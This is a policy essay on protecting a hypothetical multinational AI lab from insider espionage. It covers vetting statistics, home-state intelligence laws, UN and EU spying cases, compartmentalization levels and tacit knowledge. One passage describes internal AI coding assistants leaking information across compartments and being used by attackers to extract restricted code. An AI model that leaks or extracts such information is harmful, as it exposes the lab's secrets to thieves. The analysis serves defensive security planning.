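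The standard calls private vetting "inherently limited" and lists its adequacy as an open question. It suggests that companies may need government help, through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. In the meantime it relies on other controls, such as requiring two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, for operations on the weights.

This answer makes sense for the companies the standard was written for. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project behind the standard aims to help American labs, which would ask the US government for help. A multinational lab would have to either ask each employee's home state, which brings back the weakness in NATO's system, or let one member state investigate everyone. In the second case, the other members would be giving that state's intelligence service detailed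 files on all their best researchers.

### What a good screen would catch

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 5 are agents of foreign states. It uses a screen that catches 80 percent of agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. These rates are illustrative and probably overstate the screen's accuracy, because an intelligence service can prepare its agents for the questions.

The screen flags 4 of the 5 agents and clears the fifth. It also flags about 50 of the 995 innocent employees. Only 4 of the roughly 54 people flagged are agents, so the lab cannot fairly dismiss someone just because the screen flagged them.

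A second, independent check of those 54 people, with the same error rates, would cut the number of innocent people under suspicion to two or three. But it would probably also clear one of the four agents by mistake, leaving about two in the lab instead of one. It is also hard to make the checks independent, because a false history that passes one may well pass another that uses the same records.

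The result gets much worse if home governments do the screening. If member states placed all five agents and each state vetted its own nationals, the screen would probably catch none of them but could still flag about 50 innocent people.

Watching how staff behave after hiring could help a lab catch insiders. The US government guidance that the SL5 standard builds on cites evidence that some insider crimes follow visible warning signs, such as disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues. Looking for these signs probably works better against an angry employee than against a state's agent, who has good reason to be pleasant and productive.

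### The cost in talent and fairness

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states should handle advanced AI, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that a lab vetting strictly enough to stop foreign intelligence services could lose many of its foreign-born researchers. American AI research depends heavily on such people, and some of those the lab turned away would take their skills to a rival.

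The objection is even more serious for a multinational lab, where nearly everyone is a foreigner to most of the governments in charge. The bridge-power lab that Abecassis and colleagues propose depends on persuading leading researchers to come home from well-paid jobs. Long investigations, travel reports and restrictions on future employment would make the offer less attractive, especially to the best candidates, who have the most alternatives.

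The draft SL5 standard's tiers seem designed to let a lab restrict its harshest vetting to the few people who handle the weights, but its rules for buildings make that difficult. Every terminal on the protected network must be inside a secure zone, and only staff cleared to SenL-5, the top level, may enter one without an escort. Model development takes place on that network, so a lab that followed the draft would have to clear a large share of its researchers to SenL-5 or have them escorted all day. It could relax the rule for researchers who never touch the weights, but they would still learn the algorithmic insights, which are easier to carry out of the building than the weights are.

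Judging people by nationality would be quicker than investigating them. It also has a precedent in the US government guidance that the standard reproduces, which includes citizenship and nationality among the criteria for screening outside developers. There is a security argument for it too, because some governments recruit their citizens abroad more aggressively than others and can put pressure on relatives at home.

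The criterion is crude, though, when applied to a whole group. Suppose all five agents in the example came from one member state with 200 nationals at the lab. Excluding that nationality would remove the five agents and 195 loyal colleagues, about four times as many innocent people as the screen flagged. It would not stop agents like Rupp and Simm, nationals of trusted countries whom outside powers had recruited. The excluded state would also have little reason to keep funding the lab.

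A fairer approach would be to check each person's conduct and ties, regardless of nationality, for undeclared jobs, unexplained money and hidden contacts with officials. This would cover Ding's concealed affiliations without treating every Chinese researcher as a suspect. Some unfairness would remain, because people from some countries will have more relatives and former colleagues in government service, and will have to answer more questions about them.

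The lab could also stop relying on a single government's word. The home state could supply a documented report, as the FBI proposed after the Fuchs case, and a joint team with staff from several member states could interview the candidate and decide. This would expose a careless investigation, and a state placing an agent would have to invent a file that could withstand questions from other services. But states may refuse to share reports that reveal their intelligence sources. The files would also be dangerous, since a candid account of someone's debts, relatives and past mistakes is very useful to anyone who wants to recruit or blackmail them. The joint team would have to keep the files from the intelligence services of the governments that nominated its staff.

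## Home-state intelligence laws and the independence of international staff

A government that vets its own nationals honestly can still ask for their help after they join an international organisation. Article 100 of the UN Charter, written in 1945, prohibits this. But some national laws require citizens or companies to help intelligence services, and governments can also influence their nationals without relying on any law. Disputes at the UN and the European Union give some idea of how well a multinational AI lab could protect its staff from such pressure.

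### Article 100 and the laws that compel help

Article 100 of the UN Charter binds both staff and governments. Staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any Government" or from any other outside authority. Member states promise to respect the international character of the staff's work and "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities". The article sets no penalty for a state that breaks this promise.

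Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know of that work. It makes no exception for citizens employed abroad. Article 14, as summarised by Du and Yu (2020), lets the intelligence agencies require any relevant department, organisation or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation". A separate statute, the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (English text, China Daily, 2023), also requires citizens to maintain the "security, honor and interests of the state". A Chinese researcher who told a lab about an approach by Chinese intelligence might therefore be breaking Chinese law.

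Lawyers disagree about how much these articles changed. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Government of Canada, treats cooperation as a duty, but also describes the 2017 law as partly codifying existing practice. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued that Chinese law did not let the government force it to build hidden access into its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording mattered little, because Chinese law does not effectively restrain the government from applying pressure. If Clarke is right, amending Article 7 would do little to protect a lab.

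American and British powers apply mainly to companies. The 2024 version of Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government direct communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. It also covered other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores messages. Civil liberties groups argued that this wording could include almost any business with a router, while the Justice Department promised to interpret it narrowly. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers order a telecommunications operator to maintain a technical means of accessing data, if a judicial commissioner approves. Apple went to a tribunal in 2025 to challenge a reported order of this kind covering encrypted backups.

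Neither the United States nor Britain has a general duty of assistance like Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, and companies can challenge government orders, though often only in secret. A lab would be exposed to such orders mainly through its cloud suppliers and data centre operators. An American or British researcher could lawfully refuse an informal request from an intelligence officer, but might well agree out of patriotism.

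Under the law of treaties, a state cannot use its own statutes as an excuse for breaking a treaty. A government that used its intelligence law on UN staff would still violate Article 100. But the employee would have to answer to that government's police and courts.

### Immunity and two Soviet employees of the UN

A 1946 convention protects the UN's premises from search and its archives from seizure, wherever they are. A similar clause could cover a lab's model weights, access logs and staff files, but it would not physically stop a host state from seizing a data centre. Most UN staff have narrower protection. Courts cannot try them for what they say or do in their official work, but the Secretary-General must waive this immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

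Two Soviet employees of the UN tested the limits of this protection in 1978. According to DHRA, a personnel agency of the US Defense Department, a Navy officer working as a double agent for the FBI and naval investigators travelled on a Soviet cruise ship in August 1977. When the ship returned to New York, he gave one of its officers a note offering to sell information. Soviet agents then telephoned him with instructions, told him where to leave documents on antisubmarine warfare and paid him $16,000. On 20 May 1978 the FBI caught three men at one of the drop sites in New Jersey. Vladimir Zinyakin, a diplomat at the Soviet mission to the UN, had full immunity and was not arrested. Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, who worked for the UN itself, went to trial.

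Both men had kept a Soviet diplomatic rank while on the UN's staff, and the Soviet ambassador claimed immunity for them. In *United States v. Enger* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected the claim because spying was not part of their UN duties and a rank that Moscow alone had conferred had no effect in an American court. The judge quoted an earlier warning that wider immunity would let a hostile member state send in saboteurs with a "built-in guarantee" against prosecution. The court sentenced each man to 50 years in prison, but the United States later exchanged them for five Soviet dissidents. A state with prisoners to trade can therefore offer its agents some protection even without immunity.

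Chernyayev worked in the UN's personnel office. So did Egorov, another Soviet employee whose claim to immunity a New York court had rejected in *United States v. Egorov* (1963). Their working in the same office may be a coincidence, but personnel files would help an intelligence service choose whom to approach.

Enger and Chernyayev spied on the United States, the UN's host country, which gave it a strong reason to prosecute them. A multinational lab's host country would not have that reason if the thief worked for its own intelligence service. The lab's treaty would have to let another member state prosecute and require the host to hand over the suspect.

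Immunity also does little to protect staff from pressure by their home governments. It can block a court case over official work, but a government can still refuse to renew an employee's passport, withhold their state pension, question their parents or end their career.

### The American loyalty programme

The United States has also put pressure on UN staff. In the early 1950s a Senate committee investigated alleged communists among the Americans at the UN. Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed several who had invoked their constitutional right against self-incrimination rather than answer the committee's questions. In January 1953 President Truman issued *Executive Order 10422*, which required a full FBI field investigation of every American on, or being considered for, the UN's internationally recruited staff. A loyalty board then issued an opinion on each person. A federal court in Pennsylvania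 described these opinions as advisory in *Hinton v. Devine* (1986). The Secretary-General was formally free to ignore them, but that was difficult because the United States was both the UN's host and its largest contributor.

International judges gave the dismissed staff some protection. In 1953 the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes, awarded compensation to eleven Americans. The General Assembly questioned whether it had to pay, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that it could not refuse. In 1955 the International Labour Organization's tribunal ruled for employees of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, who had lost their posts after refusing to cooperate with the loyalty board. American courts took much longer to restrict the programme. In 1984 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* that parts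 of the order violated the right to free speech when applied to applicants to the World Health Organization.

The UN needed to know whether an American employee was secretly working for Moscow, but the US loyalty programme also gave Washington a way to punish employees for their political opinions. A multinational lab would have the same difficulty with home-state clearances. If it dismissed everyone whose government withdrew a clearance, any member state could remove a researcher who had refused to spy for it.

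### When a seconded employee breaks with home

Secondment gives a government more direct control, because the employee belongs to its civil service and is only on loan. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, joined the UN's Russian translation service in 1977 on a five-year secondment and later became a programme officer. According to the *Juridical Yearbook* (United Nations, 1987), the UN extended his contract to December 1983, and on 8 February 1983 his superior said he would request another extension for him. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day and resigned from his Soviet government positions the day after. In November the UN told him his contract would end. The *New York Times* quoted a senior aide to the Secretary-General as saying that Soviet consent was essential and that "the Soviets refused".

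The Administrative Tribunal ruled against Yakimetz in 1984. It held that he could not expect a renewal without Soviet consent, because he was on secondment. The Secretary-General could have offered him a career post but did not have to. The International Court of Justice reviewed the judgement in 1987 and found, by 11 votes to 3, that the tribunal had made no legal error about the Charter. The court did not retry the case. It accepted that the tribunal could have inferred from the officials' remarks that Soviet objections had influenced the decision more than the Secretary-General admitted, but the tribunal had not done so.

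The court also exposed a gap in Article 100, since a staff tribunal can correct the employer but has no power over a government that influences the employer's decisions. Yakimetz's complaint seemed to be that a government had improperly pressured the Secretary-General. The court saw no evidence of this, and added that the tribunal could not have ruled on a member state's conduct even if there had been some.

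Three Chinese employees of the UN, Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, did better in 1990. They had trained at a UN language course in Beijing and worked as verbatim reporters, writing up UN meetings in Chinese. Their letters of appointment described them as "on secondment from the Government of China". In 1989 their department recommended them for career posts, but the UN asked China to extend their secondments for two years. China agreed only until the end of the year and announced that it would name their successors. The three men said they had refused repeated demands to hand over their UN salaries to the Chinese mission. They also feared returning to China, and Qiu and Yao had protested against its treatment of the student demonstrations in Beijing. The UN denied them career posts. Its reasons included the confidence of Chinese delegates and the need to preserve a system in which language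 staff rotated back to China.

The United Nations Administrative Tribunal, in *Judgement No. 482*, found that the men had never been on genuine secondment, which requires written terms that the employee has agreed to and a right to return to a job at home. The UN could not produce such terms. It therefore had no right to treat China's refusal as decisive, and it had breached Article 100 by deferring to the Chinese mission. The tribunal ordered the UN to give each man a career post or pay him three years' net base salary. It did not decide the claim about the surrendered salaries, which the men had raised too late in the process.

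The tribunal did not object to staff rotation, provided it was based on proper secondments and left room for career appointments. A government that documents its secondments properly can therefore keep much of the power over a seconded employee's future that China lost in this case. The remedy was also incomplete, because the men's right to stay in the United States had ended with their jobs in January 1990, four months before the judgement, and the UN could still choose to pay them rather than take them back.

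### Hungarian intelligence in Brussels

In the most relevant case for a multinational lab, Hungary, an EU member state, was accused of spying on the European Commission. Panyi (2025), in *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán's Secret Brussels Spy Network*, drew on interviews with more than a dozen insiders, including Hungarians at the Commission whom their country's foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit. His account covers 2012 to 2018. Most of his sources are anonymous, and the Hungarian government did not answer his questions. But several officials separately described similar recruitment attempts, and people familiar with the intelligence service confirmed parts of their accounts.

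According to one source, the service used state databases to examine the background of every Hungarian at the Commission who might be useful. Officers posing as diplomats then approached some of them, offering money or career help or appealing to their patriotism. An officer whom Panyi calls V. met one official regularly from 2015 to 2017, then asked him to sign a document that would make him a secret collaborator. V. offered to arrange funding for an organisation the official cared about. The official refused. Other sources said officers had pressed Hungarian staff to change the wording of Commission reports. A member state of a joint lab could use the same kind of pressure to alter a model's training data or a safety evaluation.

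Nobody has published how many people agreed. V.'s carelessness exposed him in 2017, after some of the employees he approached had reported him. His exposure compromised the whole Brussels network.

Another officer, E., had questioned Hungarian staff while working at Hungary's mission. The service later seconded E. to a counterintelligence unit in one of the EU's security departments. A Commission official who had earlier refused to leak documents to Hungarian intelligence came across E.'s name in a staff directory. He contacted a colleague whom E. had also questioned, and together they wrote to the Commission's security department. A member of the department thanked them but said the matter was not serious, partly because the secondment would end within days. One of the officials believed E. had gained access to the entire personnel database.

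EU staff who need classified information must also pass a security check in their home country. One of Panyi's sources complained that a hostile member state learns from these checks exactly which of its citizens work on the most sensitive files.

The institutions reacted publicly only after the press reports of October 2025, when most of the alleged events were at least seven years old. A Commission spokesperson quoted by Euronews (2025) said the Commission would set up an internal group to investigate the allegations. bne IntelliNews' *Von der Leyen to confront Hungary's EU Commissioner over reported espionage attempts* (2025) reported that the Commission's president would discuss them with Olivér Várhelyi, the Hungarian commissioner, who had headed his country's mission for part of the period. The Commission told Panyi's team that it had no indication that Várhelyi had breached his obligations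 as a commissioner. The European Parliament held a debate on 23 October, according to Hermann (2025).

### What a lab's treaty could add

Career contracts would remove the leverage that the Soviet and Chinese governments had over Yakimetz and the three verbatim reporters. The lab would hire researchers directly, pay their pensions and decide alone whether to keep them. The treaty should also require host states to let employees and their families stay for some years after a job ends. Permanent posts are expensive, however, in a field where skills go out of date quickly. Even with career contracts, a government could promise a researcher a good position at home, as Hungarian officers reportedly did, or secretly top up the researcher's salary.

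The lab could ban seconded officials from posts that involve model weights, security or personnel records. This would have kept E. out of the counterintelligence unit, and it would affect few jobs. A determined state could get around the ban by having an officer resign from government, at least on paper, and apply as an ordinary candidate. V. reportedly had a slower version in mind, in which young Hungarians would train at the College of Europe and then take jobs in the EU's institutions. The ban might therefore replace some officials whose loyalties are known with agents who conceal theirs. It is still worth having, because an ordinary candidate has to compete for the post and a state cannot be sure its agent will get it.

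A duty to report recruitment approaches works best against clumsy recruiters. One Hungarian officer contacted several of the same official's colleagues within a short time, a pattern that a central office could have spotted. Such an office would need investigators from several countries and the authority to suspend a seconded official immediately, or it might dismiss warnings as the Commission's security department did. Staff would also need a promise that they could report a conversation without losing access to their work. The duty doesn't help against someone who has accepted the offer, and it puts employees in a difficult position if their home country's law makes such approaches secret.

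Member states could reduce that conflict by exempting the lab's staff from their intelligence-assistance laws in anything concerning the lab. An employee could then refuse a request without breaking the law at home. The treaty could also guarantee a job, legal help and compensation for a lost state pension to anyone who refuses, and offer their close relatives residence abroad. These guarantees would help researchers whose families can leave much more than those whose parents are old or whose brother works for the state. A government could threaten those relatives without mentioning the lab.

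Penalties would have to fall on the state as well as on its agent. Members could pay a deposit when they join, and an independent court could confiscate it or suspend the offending state's access to new models. Giving this power to judges would avoid the problem in Forethought's draft treaty, where the United States could block enforcement against itself. It would also fill the gap that the Yakimetz case exposed in Article 100.

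Violations would be hard to prove. Chinese diplomats, for example, lobbied a UN personnel director about Chinese staffing in phone calls and conference-room conversations that nobody recorded. Judges might also hesitate to suspend a member that supplies much of the lab's computing capacity. Penalties would probably deter a small member from repeated, careless recruiting, but a large member might risk them to recruit a single well-placed agent.

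A state could defeat all of these measures if it found a researcher who wanted to help, or whose family it could threaten. The treaty would mainly protect people who are willing and able to refuse. The lab would therefore also have to limit how much any one employee could give away.

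## Dividing knowledge so that no one insider holds all of it

Compartmentalization limits what one disloyal employee can give away, because each person sees only what their task requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle of their 2026 RAND framework for protecting algorithmic insights. A lab can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but insights exist in code, notes, chat messages and researchers' memories. Researchers need these insights to do their work, so the lab has to decide who learns which part.

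AI companies have often worked much more openly than this. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. The shared repository's density may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used a rival company's model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the repository.

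### What worried the experts most

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and held longer interviews with eight experts. They identified 44 ways to obtain insights without authorisation, 38 of which came from RAND's earlier work on weights. They added the other six mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking or by letting someone see a screen. The additions include drawing an employee into a seemingly innocent conversation and hiding a microphone in a meeting room, which prosecutors accuse Alfozan of doing at OpenAI.

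The specialists judged whether each method was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and whether defences could counter it. The team converted these yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale. It then looked for gaps between what attackers could do and what the defences would stop, and adjusted its proposed security levels accordingly.

The participants worried most about human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates and careful questioning. They rated such threats highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Technical controls do little to stop an employee from saying too much at a conference.

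The ranking is expert opinion, and nobody has tested it against a record of actual thefts. Three of the participants specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research, so the group probably knew more about attacks than about how restrictions would affect a research team. The published report leaves out the scores for individual methods, so readers cannot tell how much higher human intelligence scored than the other threats.

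### How a compartment handles a request

A lab grades its information by sensitivity and assigns each sensitive item to a compartment. It lists the people who may see each compartment's material and logs every transfer between compartments. Each compartment gets a codename that reveals nothing about its contents.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional company whose training team has found a recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. A thief then needs to break into only one of those people's accounts to get the whole recipe.

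In a compartmentalized company, a group codenamed ALPINE holds the recipe, and Chen works in another group, SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that answers Chen's question without describing the recipe's techniques. The person responsible for ALPINE approves the transfer, and the monitoring system logs it and raises an alert, because nothing has passed between these groups before. Chen can do her work, but a thief who took over her account could not reproduce the recipe.

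The log would also make it harder for an agent to gather all the information by asking one compartment after another, since the pattern of requests would stand out. It would not record what colleagues told each other in informal conversation.

The framework has five insight security levels (ISLs), each aimed at the attacker class of the same number. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

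| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | How the lab divides knowledge | How Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | No compartments, only secure accounts and encrypted messages | She reads the full recipe in the training team's files |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary |
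| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Codenamed compartments, with software that enforces access lists | An ALPINE researcher writes a summary, and the system logs the transfer |
| ISL4 | Most standard state operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and software that tracks copies | Two ALPINE staff approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique hidden marker |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | Separate buildings, networks, suppliers and staff | A security officer reviews the summary, and two people hand it over on removable media |

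### Life at the two highest levels

Defence contractors maintain protections comparable to ISL3. ISL4 intrudes much more on people's lives. Staff leave their phones outside secure rooms and are searched on the way out. They need approval for foreign travel, submit papers and blog posts for review, and disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. Managers rotate staff through sensitive posts and make them take holidays, because a stand-in may notice something the usual employee has been hiding. The lab may also give different people slightly altered versions of a training recipe, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source.

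At ISL5, staff work in isolated, shielded buildings and cannot discuss the most sensitive insights anywhere else. They must pass government-standard vetting and may have to live on site. Nobody works in more than one top compartment at a time, and Chen does not know who belongs to ALPINE. The shielded buildings can take years to construct and accredit, so a lab would have to start planning long before it needed them.

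Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that the strictest protections for weights would affect only small groups, because most lab work does not require reading the full model's weights. Nevo and his co-authors expect a sharper conflict between security and productivity when a lab protects insights, since it has to restrict ordinary conversations and documents as well as access to a few servers.

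### AI assistants that cross compartments

An internal AI assistant can carry information across these divisions without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the lab lets a coding assistant search all its code to improve its suggestions. A SUMMIT engineer asks for a faster way to train a model, and the assistant suggests ALPINE's method, revealing it to someone who has never opened ALPINE's files. An attacker could also deliberately use the assistant to get restricted information. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant, that let attackers extract source code from other people's private repositories.

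An AI assistant can also help an insider find out where to look. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked a staff AI tool which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to The Indian Express. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he also allegedly asked a productivity tool which rooms company leaders and outside partners used. His lawyer has said he plans to contest the emerging picture of his client. Each answer might be harmless by itself, but together they could show a spy where to put a microphone. Such questions also leave a record, which prosecutors are using as evidence.

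RAND's framework bans assistants that run on outside companies' servers from ISL4 upward. An assistant on the lab's own servers could still leak material between compartments unless it had only the permissions of the person using it. Once a model has been trained on ALPINE's documents, an access list cannot reliably control who gets that knowledge out of it. The framework calls for a review before anyone trains a model on highly sensitive insights, and for keeping the model within the same security boundary as those insights. A strict lab would therefore need a separate assistant for each compartment, trained on less material and probably less useful than a shared one. This loss would grow as AI agents did more of the research, since they could not combine results from different teams.

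### How the odds change with the size of the group

Suppose each person who knows all of a lab's methods has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being a foreign agent. If 20 people know them all, the chance that at least one is an agent is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent. With 200 people, the chance rises to about 63 percent.

Compartments reduce what an agent can take, though they do not make it less likely that the lab employs one. Suppose a method has two halves, and a different group of 20 people knows each half. If each group has a 9.5 percent chance of containing an agent, the chance that both do is about 0.9 percent. If all 40 people knew both halves, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one of them was an agent who could give away the whole method.

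Intelligence services aim for the posts that matter, so real agents are not distributed at random. Some services train their own people to become strong candidates for sensitive jobs long before choosing an organisation to target. If a service learns that only 20 people know the whole method, it will concentrate on those 20. If this raised the chance that each of them is an agent from 0.5 to 3 percent, the chance of at least one agent in the group would rise from 9.5 to 46 percent. A small group is still safer in one respect, since the lab can vet and watch 20 people much more closely than 200.

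The calculation for two halves is also too optimistic. One intelligence service could place an agent in each group and combine their reports, so the two agents would never have to meet. This would be easiest for a member state of the lab, whose nationals would have legitimate jobs in many compartments.

### Groves and Oppenheimer at Los Alamos

The leaders of the Manhattan Project disagreed about how far to divide knowledge. General Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, believed scientists there needed to understand the whole problem, and he held a regular colloquium where they discussed work from across the laboratory. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it, and relied more on isolating the site. AI Frontiers writes that people at Los Alamos could talk about their work only with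 their closest colleagues, which is closer to what Groves wanted than to what Oppenheimer allowed.

The argument for open discussion is that managers cannot always predict who will solve a problem. A physicist may know the answer to another group's problem but can offer it only after hearing about the problem. Compartments work best when people know what to ask for. Chen knew that the training recipe existed and affected her work. In a stricter lab, she might never have learned of it and would then have chosen her data without asking.

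Groves's worry looks better founded now that the spies are known. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were scientists at Los Alamos, where open discussion could help them learn about work beyond their own tasks. But Fuchs's assigned work alone gave him a great deal to pass on, and David Greenglass learned more than his job required despite the rules. Stricter compartments would probably have reduced the losses without preventing them, and nobody can say how much such compartments would have delayed the bomb.

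AI developers face the same choice, with commercial rivals close behind them. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI companies' leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly accepted that strict measures are burdensome but needed against the strongest attackers. They disagreed about when the protection justifies the burden.

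Some insights give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may do so for years. A lab could reduce the burden of compartments by letting researchers discuss the short-lived insights openly and restricting only the rest. But a new technique's importance may become clear only after many people have discussed it.

### Dividing by task or by nationality

If a multinational lab divides knowledge by task, people from several countries will work in each compartment. No employee will know everything, but a government might be able to piece it together from several of them. Suppose the lab has ten compartments and one member state has nationals in all of them. Ten employees, one from each compartment, could each describe their own part to that state's intelligence service. They would not need to send anything between compartments, so nothing unusual would appear in the lab's transfer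 log.

Dividing knowledge by nationality would limit what each government could learn from its own citizens. One country's staff might develop the model's architecture while another's worked on training methods, and each government would learn only its own part unless it recruited foreigners. RAND's ISL5 similarly limits access to people within a single national clearance system and excludes routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. That rule could suit an American company guarding against China. In a multinational lab, it would restrict each of the most important insights to staff from one member country.

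The result would be several national labs that exchange finished components. Each country could withhold its know-how during a dispute, or take it along if it left. The other members would have trouble checking a component for hidden changes, because they would not know how it worked. One country would also have to combine the components into a single model, and it would learn more than the others, who would have helped pay for a model they could not rebuild.

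Sorting people by nationality would also waste talent. AI Frontiers cites one count in which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers earned their first degrees in China. A lab would have to decide whether a Chinese-born Canadian belonged in the Canadian compartment, and might exclude the best person for the work.

A better compromise would be to mix nationalities within teams but cap how many of the top compartments any one country's nationals could join, perhaps at six out of ten. No government could then collect everything from its own citizens, and people from several countries could still check each other's work. Two governments could get around the cap by pooling what they learned, and the Five Eyes countries in Forethought's plan already share intelligence. A government could also recruit a foreign researcher. The largest member would probably object most, because it would have to keep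 its researchers out of four compartments even where they were the best qualified.

The lab's scientific leaders would need an exemption from any cap on how much one insider may know, because they have to decide which methods to combine. The lab could keep this group small and watch it closely, but its members would still know how everything worked after they left.

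## Know-how that leaves with returning staff

Every researcher who leaves a multinational AI lab takes home some of what they learned there, and security searches can't detect it. Its value to the next employer depends partly on how much of the lab's expertise is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn through practice and struggle to write down. The more of the expertise is tacit, the more valuable a returning employee is compared with a stolen document. Some of the best evidence comes from studies of lasers and nuclear weapons.

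### Lasers that nobody built from written instructions

In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory built a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser, and kept it secret for two years. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how other laboratories learned to make one, drawing on interviews at seven British laboratories and the five North American ones that had helped them. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build one using written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Of the 12 transfers of know-how that Collins mapped, 4 involved people moving for a long period.

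Some of the omissions were deliberate. One scientist said that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But laboratories with working lasers often did not know which features mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised from experience that another group's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then considered insignificant. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, and its laser worked.

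A security officer could not have classified the transformer's importance, because almost nobody had recognised it. An AI lab would have the same difficulty classifying habits that its researchers follow without thinking.

A later case took much longer. Western laboratories tried for years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire, a candidate material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, and succeeded only in 1999, about 20 years after the original work. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. But the two sides also distrusted each other, and people who doubt a result have less reason to spend money repeating it. The *Nature* editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

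### Practical skill in nuclear weapons

*Knowing Machines* includes a study by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of whether tacit knowledge matters in building nuclear weapons. The first plans for Los Alamos provided for 6 theoretical physicists and 12 experimentalists, plus their assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because practical tasks such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles were difficult. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed.

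Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet project had nobody who had worked on it. The Soviets still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took to build the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said his scientists had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. His claim seems hard to reconcile with the American estimate that espionage saved at least 18 months, and he had an interest in crediting his own team. But the documents let the Soviets pursue fewer approaches at once, which may have spared them much wasted effort without making the remaining work any easier.

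MacKenzie acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. The designers may have exaggerated the need for experience because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing. Nearly every country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so we cannot tell from the length of a programme how long the design took. And the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, so a new team can apparently make up for its inexperience if it has enough people and money.

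### Britain rebuilds the bomb from memory

In January 1947, five months after the McMahon Act had ended most American help, British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The wartime British mission at Los Alamos had 19 members, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Under their agreement with the Americans, they had left their written records behind.

William Penney, a member of the mission, led the weapon project. By 1 July 1947 he had written a description of the American bomb that divided the work into tasks and listed the questions still to answer. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, it was about as detailed as the one Fuchs gave the Soviets. James Tuck, another member of the mission, produced a much fuller technical account known as "Tuck's Bible", according to the site's *United Kingdom*. Fuchs was especially helpful because, as MacKenzie explains, spying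 had given him an outstanding memory of the work and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers out of Los Alamos.

The team could therefore list the bomb's parts and explain how the bomb worked, but it often did not know how to make the parts. Nobody on the team could make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve or react with. The explosive lenses shrank unevenly as they set, and the team eventually filled the gaps with adhesive tape. An early plan had provided for fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, including reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 people, not counting its industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

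Britain tested the bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. Missing skills were only part of the reason it took five years. Even a perfect manual could not have brought the test forward by much, because the British plant produced its first plutonium metal only about six months beforehand, and the bomb also needed some Canadian plutonium.

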